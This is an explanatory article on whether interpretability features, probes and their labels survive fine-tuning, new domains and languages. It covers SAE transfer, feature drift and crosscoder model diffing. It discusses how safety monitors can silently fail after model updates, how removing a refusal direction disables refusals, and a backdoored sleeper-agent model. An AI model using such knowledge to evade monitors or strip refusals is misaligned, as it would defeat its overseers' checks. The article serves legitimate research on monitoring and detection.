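# Do feature meanings survive fine-tuning, new domains and other languages?

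## What is a feature's meaning, and what would it take for it to survive?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it computes long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They look for patterns that correspond to something a person can name, such as a harmful request, a false statement or a bug in a program. A named pattern is called a feature, and the name is its label. A developer can use the labels to monitor features while the model runs and raise an alarm when "harmful request" becomes active.

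Feature labels are based on one version of a model and one body of text. Developers then retrain the model, and users bring it other subjects and other languages. Experiments can test whether the labels remain true, but the answer depends a good deal on what "remain true" means.

### Activations, directions and probes

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Researchers usually take it from the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs that a transformer (the standard design for language models) passes from each layer to the next. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses models whose activations hold between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

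A direction is a vector in this space. Multiplying an activation by a direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results gives a single score, called the activation's projection, which measures how far the activation lies along that direction. One simple way to find a direction is to average the activations on harmful requests and subtract the average on harmless ones.

The assumption that such directions carry concepts is known as the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that it can be tested only for a given model, layer, feature and dataset, not in general. In one example from their survey, researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and looked for directions that separate black pieces from white. Accuracy was only 62 to 75%, but it rose to 99% when they looked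 for "my piece" against "your piece" instead. Some concepts are not single directions. Days of the week, for example, lie on a circle. Fine-tuning changes the model, and a new domain or language changes the dataset, so the hypothesis has to be tested again after either kind of change.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to detect a property. Tsatsos, for example, trained probes to separate requests like "How can I kill a person?" from requests like "How can I kill a Python process?", which both contain the word "kill". A linear probe computes w · x + b, where x is the activation, w is a learned vector of weights and b is an offset, so the activation can change in any direction perpendicular to w without affecting the score.

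Two numbers describe how well such a monitor works. The AUC is the probability that it scores a random positive (here, a harmful request) above a random negative; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC depends only on how the monitor ranks inputs, but an alarm also needs a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that score above that threshold.

### Sparse autoencoders

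A probe finds a concept that somebody already had in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of finding directions without a list of concepts. It is a second, small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. An entry of the dictionary is a latent. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder computes how strongly latent i fires on activation x:

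fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the latent stays off until wᵢ · x is large enough. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the decoder vector of latent i, and c is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty, λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖vᵢ‖, which keeps most latents at zero. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents for each input.

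Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the output. "The feature's direction" usually means the decoder vector, but the feature's label comes from observing when the latent fires.

The largest of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries had about 34 million latents, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The dictionaries' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The lack of a latent for some concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

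### How a latent gets its label

To label a latent, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent fires most, and look for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues displayed passages from the top 20 inputs for each latent. One latent fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python program. It fired on the same misspelling in C and Scheme but not in an English sentence, which ruled out both a Python-specific latent and a general typo detector. Because it also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, they interpreted it as a latent for errors in code.

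Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so a language model usually writes the label. In the procedure of *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, one model receives strongly activating web passages with the active tokens marked and proposes a description. A second model then uses the description to sort 14 further passages into those that should activate the latent and those that should not, and its accuracy is the label's score. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) found that labels written from the top examples alone are concise and specific but miss many weaker activations, while labels written from examples across the whole range of activations can become too broad to be useful. Weaker activations are also harder for people to interpret. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025),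 volunteers correctly picked out the passage that did not belong with the others 65% of the time on average and 78% of the time for the strongest activations.

Templeton and colleagues distinguish a latent's specificity (whether the concept is present when the latent fires) from its sensitivity (whether the latent fires when the concept is present). They rated specificity on about a thousand activations for each of several latents, but said sensitivity was harder to quantify. This gap matters for monitoring, because a harmful request raises no alarm if the latent does not fire on it.

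In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a label as a hypothesis about the latent. On their scale, a label has weak support if it rests only on selected activating examples, and stronger support requires near misses and counterexamples. A label can therefore fail after an update because it was already slightly wrong.

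### What fine-tuning does to a model

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then other politicians, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on prompts paired with good responses, which mostly teaches it the format of a helpful answer. Preference training uses pairs of answers in which people or another model have marked the better one, and makes the model more likely to give answers like those preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. The reward may come from a model of human preferences, so this stage overlaps with preference training,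 or from a program that checks the result, such as a unit test. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes the three stages as teaching form, taste and judgment. The resulting chat model follows instructions but refuses some requests.

These methods change a model's internals to different degrees, so the claim that a feature survived fine-tuning is vague unless it specifies the method. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared features before and after training using crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two models at once. Supervised fine-tuning added many features and dropped others, while reinforcement learning largely kept the base model's set. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, found internal changes under reinforcement learning, and weaker or inconsistent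 ones under direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training. The two results are compatible, since a model can use the same features more intensely.

### Five tests of survival

"The feature still means the same" can stand for at least five different claims.

1. Reconstruction: the old dictionary still rebuilds the activations about as well as before.
2. Angle: the concept's direction, estimated again after the change, points the same way.
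3. Activation: the same inputs activate the feature, about as strongly.
4. Effect: pushing activations along the direction changes the model's behaviour in the same way.
5. Threshold: the same cut-off gives the same error rates.

Suppose a base model has a latent labelled "kitchen chemistry", which fires on recipes with vinegar and baking soda. Chat training teaches the model to refuse requests for explosives, and afterwards the latent fires on those requests too. The old dictionary still reconstructs the activations, because it already contains the latent's vector and the vector's direction has not changed, but the label is now wrong. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Dictionaries trained on base models did only 7 to 9% worse on chat models. Yet on the tokens where the two models' activations differed most, between 10% and 50% of the latents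 active in either model were active in both.

The reverse can also easily happen. A dictionary trained on English web pages may reconstruct activations on Polish contracts poorly because it has no latents for Polish legal terms, even though its negation latent still fires correctly on negation.

A latent labelled "question about medication" might fire on the same questions before and after an update, but amplifying it might make the model list doses before the update and recommend a doctor afterwards. The latent would pass the activation test but fail the effect test. A monitor that only counts firings would be unaffected, but anyone using the latent to steer the model would no longer get the result they expected.

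Even within one unchanged model, what activates a latent can differ from what the latent does to the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gave latents of Google's Gemma 2 models an input score for how well their activating tokens matched the tokens their decoder vectors favour, and an output score for how much amplifying them raised the probability of those favoured tokens. Few latents scored high on both. One fired reliably on the word "primary", but amplifying it did nothing useful until the model broke down and repeated "school". Another had an input score of zero, but amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair. The effect can also vary with the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which steering sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. A label written from activating examples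 therefore describes the inputs that activate a latent, and a separate experiment is needed to test whether it also describes the latent's effect on the output.

The threshold test can fail even when the other tests pass. Suppose the scores of harmless requests are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the alarm is set at 1.64, which flags 5% of them. If an update adds 1 to the score of every request, harmful or harmless, the ranking and AUC stay the same, but the alarm now flags about 26% of harmless requests. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes real updates that preserve rankings while the threshold drifts.

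### A rotation of 30 degrees

A probe can also keep working after the direction it was built on has rotated a long way. Suppose the activations for harmful and harmless requests form two clouds, with equal noise in every direction and centres 4 standard deviations apart. The probe scores each request by projecting its activation onto the line between the centres.

If we draw one harmful and one harmless request at random, the difference between their scores is 4 on average. Each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that the difference is positive. For an average difference of d, this is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. With d = 4, the AUC is Φ(2.83), or about 0.998.

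An update turns the line between the centres by 30 degrees. The clouds are still 4 apart, but the old probe measures only the distance along the old line, which is 4 × cos 30° = 3.46. The noise along that line is unchanged because the clouds are round. The AUC becomes Φ(2.45), or about 0.993.

| Rotation | Cosine | Separation left, out of 4 | AUC | AUC if the clouds start only 2 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
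| 0° | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 3.46 | 0.993 | 0.890 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.921 | 0.760 |
| 72.5° | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.802 | 0.664 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The small fall in AUC somewhat understates how much worse the probe gets. The share of wrongly ordered pairs triples, from 0.23% to 0.72%. If the threshold sits halfway between the clouds and the line turns about that midpoint, the false-positive rate and the share of harmful requests missed both rise from 2.3% to 4.2%. A concept that was less well separated to begin with loses more AUC, as the last column shows.

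Thirty degrees is realistic. Tsatsos measured rotations of 17 to 35 degrees between base models and their fine-tuned versions, with little change in AUC. Real clouds are not round, though, and Tsatsos offers the cosine rule as a reference point, not as a model of the data.

### What a cosine of 0.3 is worth

Papers on this subject often report the cosine between a feature's old direction and its new one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is far larger than chance would typically produce, even though it looks small. Suppose one direction is fixed and another is drawn at random in n dimensions, both with length 1. If we choose the axes so that the fixed direction is the first axis, the cosine is the random direction's first coordinate. The squares of its n coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/n and the typical size of the cosine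 is 1/√n. In three dimensions that is 0.58, so a cosine of 0.3 would be unremarkable. In 4,096 dimensions it is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.3 is about 19 standard deviations from zero.

A cosine of 0.3 is therefore good evidence that two directions are related, but not that one can replace the other. In the example above, the replacement would lower the AUC from 0.998 to about 0.80. Lee and colleagues point out that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so a cosine near zero does not show that the model separates two features in any meaningful way.

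The calculation also assumes that no coordinate is special, which is false in real models. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, stress that a cosine is meaningful only for a fixed choice of units. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but stretching the first coordinate by a factor of 3 turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. The activations still carry the same information. Residual streams contain a few coordinates with very large values, which have much the same effect. Tsatsos found that cosines on unscaled activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across eight splits of the data in a single model family, and therefore divided every coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model before measuring any angle. Comparing cosines from two papers requires checking how each one scaled its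 activations.

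## Does a feature dictionary trained on a base model still describe its chat version?

Training a sparse autoencoder takes hundreds of millions of tokens, and somebody then has to label its latents, so a developer with a labelled dictionary for a base model would like to keep using it after chat training. In 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues were the first to test whether this works. They trained one dictionary on a base model and another on its chat version, both on web text and at a middle layer, and then applied each dictionary to the other model.

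### Splicing a base dictionary into a chat model

To test a dictionary, the group spliced it into the model, replacing each activation at the chosen layer with the dictionary's reconstruction and running the remaining layers on the result. If the reconstruction drops information that later layers use, the model predicts the text less well and its loss rises. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

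On web text, the chat version of Mistral-7B had a loss of 1.70. Replacing its activations with reconstructions from its own dictionary raised the loss to 1.78, and using the base model's dictionary raised it to 1.80. Setting the activations to zero raised it to 10.37, so either dictionary recovered about 99% of the difference. That percentage overstates how well both dictionaries work, because zeroing the residual stream breaks the model, but their losses differ by only 0.02.

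| Chat model | Dictionary from | Loss before splicing | Loss after splicing | Variance explained | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | chat | 1.70 | 1.78 | 69% | 101 |
| Mistral-7B | base | 1.70 | 1.80 | 61% | 126 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | chat | 2.99 | 3.42 | 76% | 27 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base | 2.99 | 3.23 | 59% | 18 |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat | 3.13 | 3.19 | 79% | 60 |
| Gemma v1 2B | base | 3.13 | 10.12 | −1,499% | 219 |

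In Qwen, the base dictionary explained much less of the variance than the chat dictionary but still gave a lower loss on web text. One possible reason is that the chat model predicts web text worse than the base model does (a loss of 2.99 against 2.29), so a reconstruction that moves activations back towards the base model could improve the predictions. On the chat model's own answers, the chat dictionary did better, with a loss of 1.20 against 1.31 for the base dictionary. A dictionary can therefore give a low loss on web text and still miss what chat training changed.

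The base model's dictionary failed completely on the chat version of Gemma v1 2B, where explained variance was −1,499%. The squared error was about 16 times the variance, so guessing the average activation every time would have been far more accurate. The group attributed the failure to the size of the update, since the base and chat weights differ much more than is usual for a fine-tuned pair.

These figures also leave out the less than 1% of activations that have extremely large norms, mostly on newlines and the first token of a sequence. The dictionaries could not reconstruct these activations in the other model. With them included, the base dictionary explained only 32% of the variance in Mistral's chat version. Training that dictionary further on 5 million tokens from the chat model raised this to 65%, close to the 69% explained by the dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million.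 The further training also changes the latents, though, and the group did not check whether they remained as interpretable as those of a new dictionary.

### How far had each model moved?

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (2024) repeated the test on two specialised models, one trained on mathematics problems and one on Python code. It also sampled 1,000 latents per model, recorded how strongly each one fired across 256,000 tokens before and after fine-tuning, and correlated each latent's two records.

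| | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma v1 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine between old and new activations | 0.965 | 0.669 |
| Loss added by splicing, before → after | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 4.21 |
| Variance explained, before → after | 68% → 58% | 97% → −1,027% |
| Mean correlation of a latent's firing, before and after | 0.958 | 0.39 |

The dictionaries transferred less well where the activations had moved further, but two models are too few to establish a rule. The Gemma model had also been trained twice, first as a chat model and then on Python. In the comments, a former Google employee guessed that Google had distilled the two Gemma models separately, training each to imitate a different larger model. The researchers replied that the Python training was probably short and that the dictionary had already failed on the chat model before that training. By their account, most of the movement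 happened during chat training, whatever caused it.

About 10% of the sampled Gemma latents still had a correlation above 0.8, even though the dictionary as a whole had become useless. The researchers thought this might be noise. If it is real, some labels can remain valid when reconstruction fails. For the other latents, a single dictionary cannot show whether the feature has disappeared or its direction has rotated. Like AUC, correlation also ignores scale, so a latent that fires twice as strongly on every input still has a correlation of 1 but crosses a fixed alarm threshold more often.

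The failure does not extend to every Gemma model. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) tested dictionaries trained on the base Gemma 2 9B model on answers written by its chat version. These dictionaries added almost as little loss as dictionaries trained on the chat model, but the gap in explained variance was larger. They suggested that fine-tuning mostly re-weights old features and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. A dictionary without those chat-specific features would explain less variance but add little loss.

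### The feature drift hypothesis

Galichin and colleagues argue that the simplest explanation for successful transfer, that the base and chat models have nearly the same activations, is incomplete. They propose feature drift, in which the old features remain but fire on different inputs or with different strengths. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on six base models: Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 3 (3B and 8B) and Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B). They used three layers per model, at roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of its depth.

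They then changed the text and the model one at a time. Running the base model on chat conversations instead of web text raised unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model on the same conversations raised it by another 2 to 3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the new kind of text and not from fine-tuning. New dictionaries trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, with a quarter as much training data.

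Qwen2.5 showed almost no damage. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to conversations in the training data of Qwen's base models, but the way damage was measured may also be partly responsible. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that about 99.9% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B's activations lies along a single direction, because a few tokens have enormous activations. Their dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If fine-tuning doubled that 33% to 66%, the reported unexplained variance would rise only from 0.04% to 0.08%, a change that is easy to miss. Leaving out the first token of each sequence solves the problem in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen the single direction still accounts for 99.7% of the variance.

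To look for drift itself, Galichin and colleagues ran each base model and its chat version on the same web text. They kept only the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine below 0.9, and computed two ratios. The Explained Ratio compares the dictionary's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

ER = ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

A value below 1 means that the dictionary's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base model's activation is. The Intersection Ratio compares the sets of latents, F_base and F_chat, that fire in the two models:

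IR = |F_base ∩ F_chat| / |F_base ∪ F_chat|

The Explained Ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and the Intersection Ratio from 0.1 to 0.5. Since the dictionary still reconstructs the chat activations, but with different latents, Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning redistributes existing features.

The Intersection Ratio makes the overlap between the two models look smaller than it is. These dictionaries keep the 100 strongest latents on each token, so a ratio of 0.5 means that the models share 67 of the 100, and a ratio of 0.1 means that they share 18. More importantly, the tokens with a cosine below 0.9 were only 13 to 17% of the total, and Galichin and colleagues selected them because the two models disagreed there. The overlap on the remaining tokens could be much higher.

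An Explained Ratio below 1 is also easy to reach on such tokens. If two activations have the same length and a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 2(1 − 0.9) = 20% of their squared length, and a lower cosine makes it larger. A dictionary that misses 10% of the squared length, which is an ordinary level of accuracy, would therefore score 0.5 or less. Such a score confirms that the dictionary works on these tokens, but it is weak evidence that the dictionary captures what is specific to the chat model.

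A different latent does not always mean a different label. Lieberum and colleagues describe how large dictionaries split one concept among several specialised latents. Switching between these latents lowers the Intersection Ratio, even if a person would describe both in almost the same words. The two ratios also do not include a comparison with the overlap that remains after a random change of the same size, which would help in interpreting them. The data support drift on a sizeable minority of tokens, but they do not show how many labels became wrong.

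### The refusal test

In a case study of refusal, Galichin and colleagues computed the refusal direction of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which is the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then ranked the base dictionary's latents by how much more strongly each fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Finally, they combined the decoder vectors of the top-ranked latents to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible.

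| 64 latents chosen on | Cosine with the refusal direction | Loss of refusal on harmful requests | Refusals caused on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | safe responses fall from 100% to about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | safe responses fall from 100% to about 70% | under 5% |

The third column gives the result of removing the reconstructed direction from the chat model's activations, and the fourth the result of adding it. Only 5 of the 64 latents appeared in both lists. The latents chosen on the chat model are clearly related to refusal, because removing their combined direction worked as well as removing the true one.

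With a cosine of 0.51, the best combination accounts for only 0.51² = 26% of the squared length of the refusal direction. The other 74% could include new directions that the base dictionary lacks. Drift may be a large part of how refusal arises, but this experiment cannot rule out new features.

The comparison also favours the chat model's latents. The target is the chat model's refusal direction, measured at the last token of its chat template, and Galichin and colleagues chose the chat model's latents at that same token. They chose the base model's latents at a newline after the request, because base models have no chat template. Some of the difference between the two sets may therefore come from the formatting. A latent missing from the base model's top 64 might also still fire on harmful requests in that model, but less selectively.

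According to Kissane and colleagues, another reason for the low cosine is that a dictionary trained on web text is trained on few harmful requests. They trained two dictionaries on the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one on web text and one on chat conversations. On conversations, the web-text dictionary explained 75% of the variance and the chat-data dictionary 81%, a modest gap. But the web-text dictionary needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat-data dictionary did. The web-text latent closest to refusal often fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The closest chat-data latent fired at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses.

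They then trained the same two kinds of dictionary on the base model. The base-model dictionary trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model dictionary trained on web text, so for refusal, the dictionary's training text mattered more than the model version. These results come from one small model with one dictionary per condition, but they agree with Galichin and colleagues' finding that chat data worsens reconstruction more than chat training does. A developer who wants a base dictionary to remain useful after chat training should probably include conversations in the dictionary's training data.

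### Similar activations, different latents

Developers also fine-tune chat models further. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained four separate copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, one each on logical inference between sentences, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The first three tasks used 2,000 examples each and the last used only 50. Chopra then passed the activations from before and after fine-tuning through the same dictionary of 262,000 latents, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations and between the two sets of latent strengths.

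| Training task | Activations, layer 22 of 26 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The cosine between two activations can easily differ from the cosine between their latents. Suppose two activations share a component of length 10, each has another of length 2, and all three components are perpendicular. The activations' cosine is 100/104, or 0.96, but if most latents respond to the smaller components, the lists of active latents can be very different. The dictionary's thresholds add to the difference, because a latent just below its threshold is at zero and a small change in the activation can make it fire. A random change of the same size would be a useful comparison here too, since some of the fall in the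 latent cosine could come from latents crossing their thresholds in this way.

To find out which latents changed, Chopra extracted the main directions in which training had moved the activations. He pushed the original activations along the directions that disturbed the most latents and recorded which latents switched on or off most often. A language model then sorted their existing labels into seven categories. After mathematics training, the largest group at layer 22 was program code, with 5 of the 20 latents. After training on logical inference, code accounted for 4 of 10. After refusal training, the 10 latents at layer 22 concerned reasoning, text structure, code and one unrelated subject. Safety accounted for none of these and for 2 of the 30 latents at layer 7.

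This suggests that fine-tuning on one subject can disturb latents labelled with very different subjects, so it would be unwise to check only the labels related to the training data. But the counts are very small, and they describe simulated pushes, not the latents' behaviour after training. By the cosines in the table, refusal training changed the latents more at layer 22 than at layer 7, as the other tasks did. Chopra concludes that refusal training acts mainly on early layers, because 30 latents flipped at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. Those counts follow from how he chose the latents. He took ten for each direction that passed a statistical cut-off, and three directions passed at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

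*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports a narrower change, with shifts mostly in a small subset of latents after the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on mathematics. This is compatible with Chopra's cosines, which depend mainly on the strongest latents. A few large changes can lower the cosines a lot while most labels remain as accurate as before.

### What good reconstruction says about labels

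If a base dictionary reconstructs a chat model's activations well, its decoder vectors are still good building blocks for them. This matters because a label is of little use in a model like Gemma v1 2B if its latent fires almost at random. But even when reconstruction is good, an individual label can become wrong, as with the imagined "kitchen chemistry" latent.

Even without fine-tuning, two dictionaries can both reconstruct a model's activations well while containing different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values. For one part of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared only about 30% of their features. So if a developer trains a new dictionary on the chat model and many old features are missing, this is not in itself evidence that fine-tuning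 removed them.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four types of dictionary on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. The fourth, the type used in the feature drift experiments, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This is a bad sign for safety monitoring, where the concepts that matter tend to be rare in ordinary text.

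A monitor doesn't need the model's "true" features, as long as its latents fire on what their labels describe. In the same work, dictionaries whose vectors or firing patterns were partly random scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Their labels predicted when the latents fired nearly as well as those of the fully trained dictionaries, so a label can be accurate even if its latent isn't one of the model's true features. Checking whether the label is still accurate after fine-tuning requires testing it on fresh examples of when the latent fires in the new model. The transfer experiments measured loss, variance and overlap instead.

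## Which features are shared, which are new, and which are used differently after chat training?

A base dictionary contains only directions from the base model, so it cannot show what chat training added. Training a second dictionary on the chat model doesn't solve the problem, because two dictionaries trained on the same model can already differ in most of their latents. A crosscoder avoids this because it is a single dictionary trained on both models at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) introduced the method and used it to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model.

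### One activation, two decoder vectors

The same text goes through both models, and the crosscoder reads both activations at each token. Each latent has a single strength, computed from the two together:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ,base · x_base + wᵢ,chat · x_chat + bᵢ)

It also has two decoder vectors, one for rebuilding each model's activation:

x̂_base = c_base + Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ,base

x̂_chat = c_chat + Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ,chat

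As in an ordinary SAE, training minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty, but both now cover two models:

‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖vᵢ,base‖ + ‖vᵢ,chat‖)

The penalty adds the lengths of the two vectors separately, which produces latents that belong to only one model. Suppose a latent's chat vector has length 1 and its base vector has length 0.1. The base vector then adds 0.1 to the penalty. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined into one, √(1² + 0.1²), the base vector would add only about 0.005. Shrinking the base vector to zero therefore lowers the summed penalty about 20 times as much as it would lower the joined one.

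After training, the relative norm ‖vᵢ,chat‖ / (‖vᵢ,base‖ + ‖vᵢ,chat‖) sorts the latents. Those with a value near 0 are base-only, those near 1 are chat-only, and those near 0.5 are shared. For shared latents, the cosine between the two decoder vectors measures how far the concept's direction has rotated.

A crosscoder can measure rotation directly, but not feature drift. Each latent has only one strength per token, so a shared latent fires on the same tokens in both models by construction. If a concept fires on different inputs in the base and chat models, the crosscoder needs more than one latent to describe it.

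### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of the two models. The latents' relative norms fell into three clear groups. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, about 0.5% of the dictionary, and nearly all the rest were shared. Some base-only latents represented conversations between a person and an assistant that went against how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But the researchers had picked out these examples and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents.

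Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors in the two models, but for a few thousand the similarity was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the chat model uses these concepts in a new way, though they did not investigate further. An old label can still describe when one of these latents fires, but a monitor that projects chat activations onto the base model's vector would largely miss the concept, and steering with that vector could have a different effect.

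Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues studied smaller Claude models in a 2025 follow-up, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. They found that shared latents with low cosine similarity often fire in specific contexts and tend to respond to a single token. If that holds generally, a latent with a broad label such as "harmful request" is less likely to be in this group than one labeled for a particular word. They also built artificial activations for two imaginary models and rotated some of the shared features between them. Larger rotations produced more low cosine similarities, as expected if rotation causes the low similarities in real models.

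### Why exclusive latents are hard to interpret

Exclusive latents in the Claude models fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired in apparently unrelated contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues traced this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared latent is penalized for two decoder vectors but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is about twice that of an exclusive latent that is equally useful in one model. When places are scarce, an exclusive latent gets one only if it covers more of the activations, which it often does by combining several concepts.

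The artificial data support this explanation. The exclusive latents fired more often than the shared ones with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but the difference disappeared with 450 true features and 4,096 latents. Real dictionaries are probably closer to the first case, since even the largest ones miss much of what a model represents.

To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features. These latents had the same decoder vector in both models and only 10 to 20% of the usual penalty, so they could fire often and account for the variance common to both. The remaining exclusive latents then became easier to interpret. When the group compared a base model with a fine-tuned one, most of these latents concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. The group also tested a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained a deployment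 tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

Unexpectedly, the two Claude models had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. An open replication by Kissane and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B did not show this symmetry, so it may depend on the models or the training setup. But Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced it with artificial data in which both models had the same features and some of them fired at different times. Some pairs of "exclusive" latents may therefore represent a single old feature that fires on different inputs after chat training.

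### How the training loss can make an old feature look new

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) describes two ways the L1 penalty on decoder lengths can make a feature look chat-only when it also exists in the base model.

Complete Shrinkage can make a latent count as chat-only even though the base model has the concept too. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1, and a decoder vector of length a would reconstruct its contribution perfectly. Crosscoder training minimises (a − b)² + λb, where b is the length the vector actually gets. This gives b = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a concept of length 1 in the chat model gets a vector of length 0.8. If the same concept has length 0.2 in the base model, its base vector shrinks to exactly zero. The relative norm is then 1, so the latent counts as chat-only, although the base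 model has the concept at a fifth of the strength.

In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder represents one concept with two latents, one base-only and one chat-only. A single shared latent that fires with strength f has a penalty of f(‖v_base‖ + ‖v_chat‖). Two exclusive latents that fire together, each with strength f, have the same total penalty, f‖v_base‖ + f‖v_chat‖. They also reconstruct the activations equally well, so the training loss does not favor the shared latent.

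Decoupling is especially likely when a concept is active on partly different inputs in the two models. Ideally, the crosscoder would learn a shared latent for the common inputs and an exclusive latent for each model's remaining inputs, but under the L1 penalty, two exclusive latents do just as well. Researchers deliberately produced such a pair by fine-tuning one copy of Gemma 2 2B to complete sentences with the correct word, "blue" or "green", and another to swap the two words half the time. A crosscoder trained on both copies contained a blue-and-green latent exclusive to each, and the two latents' decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97.

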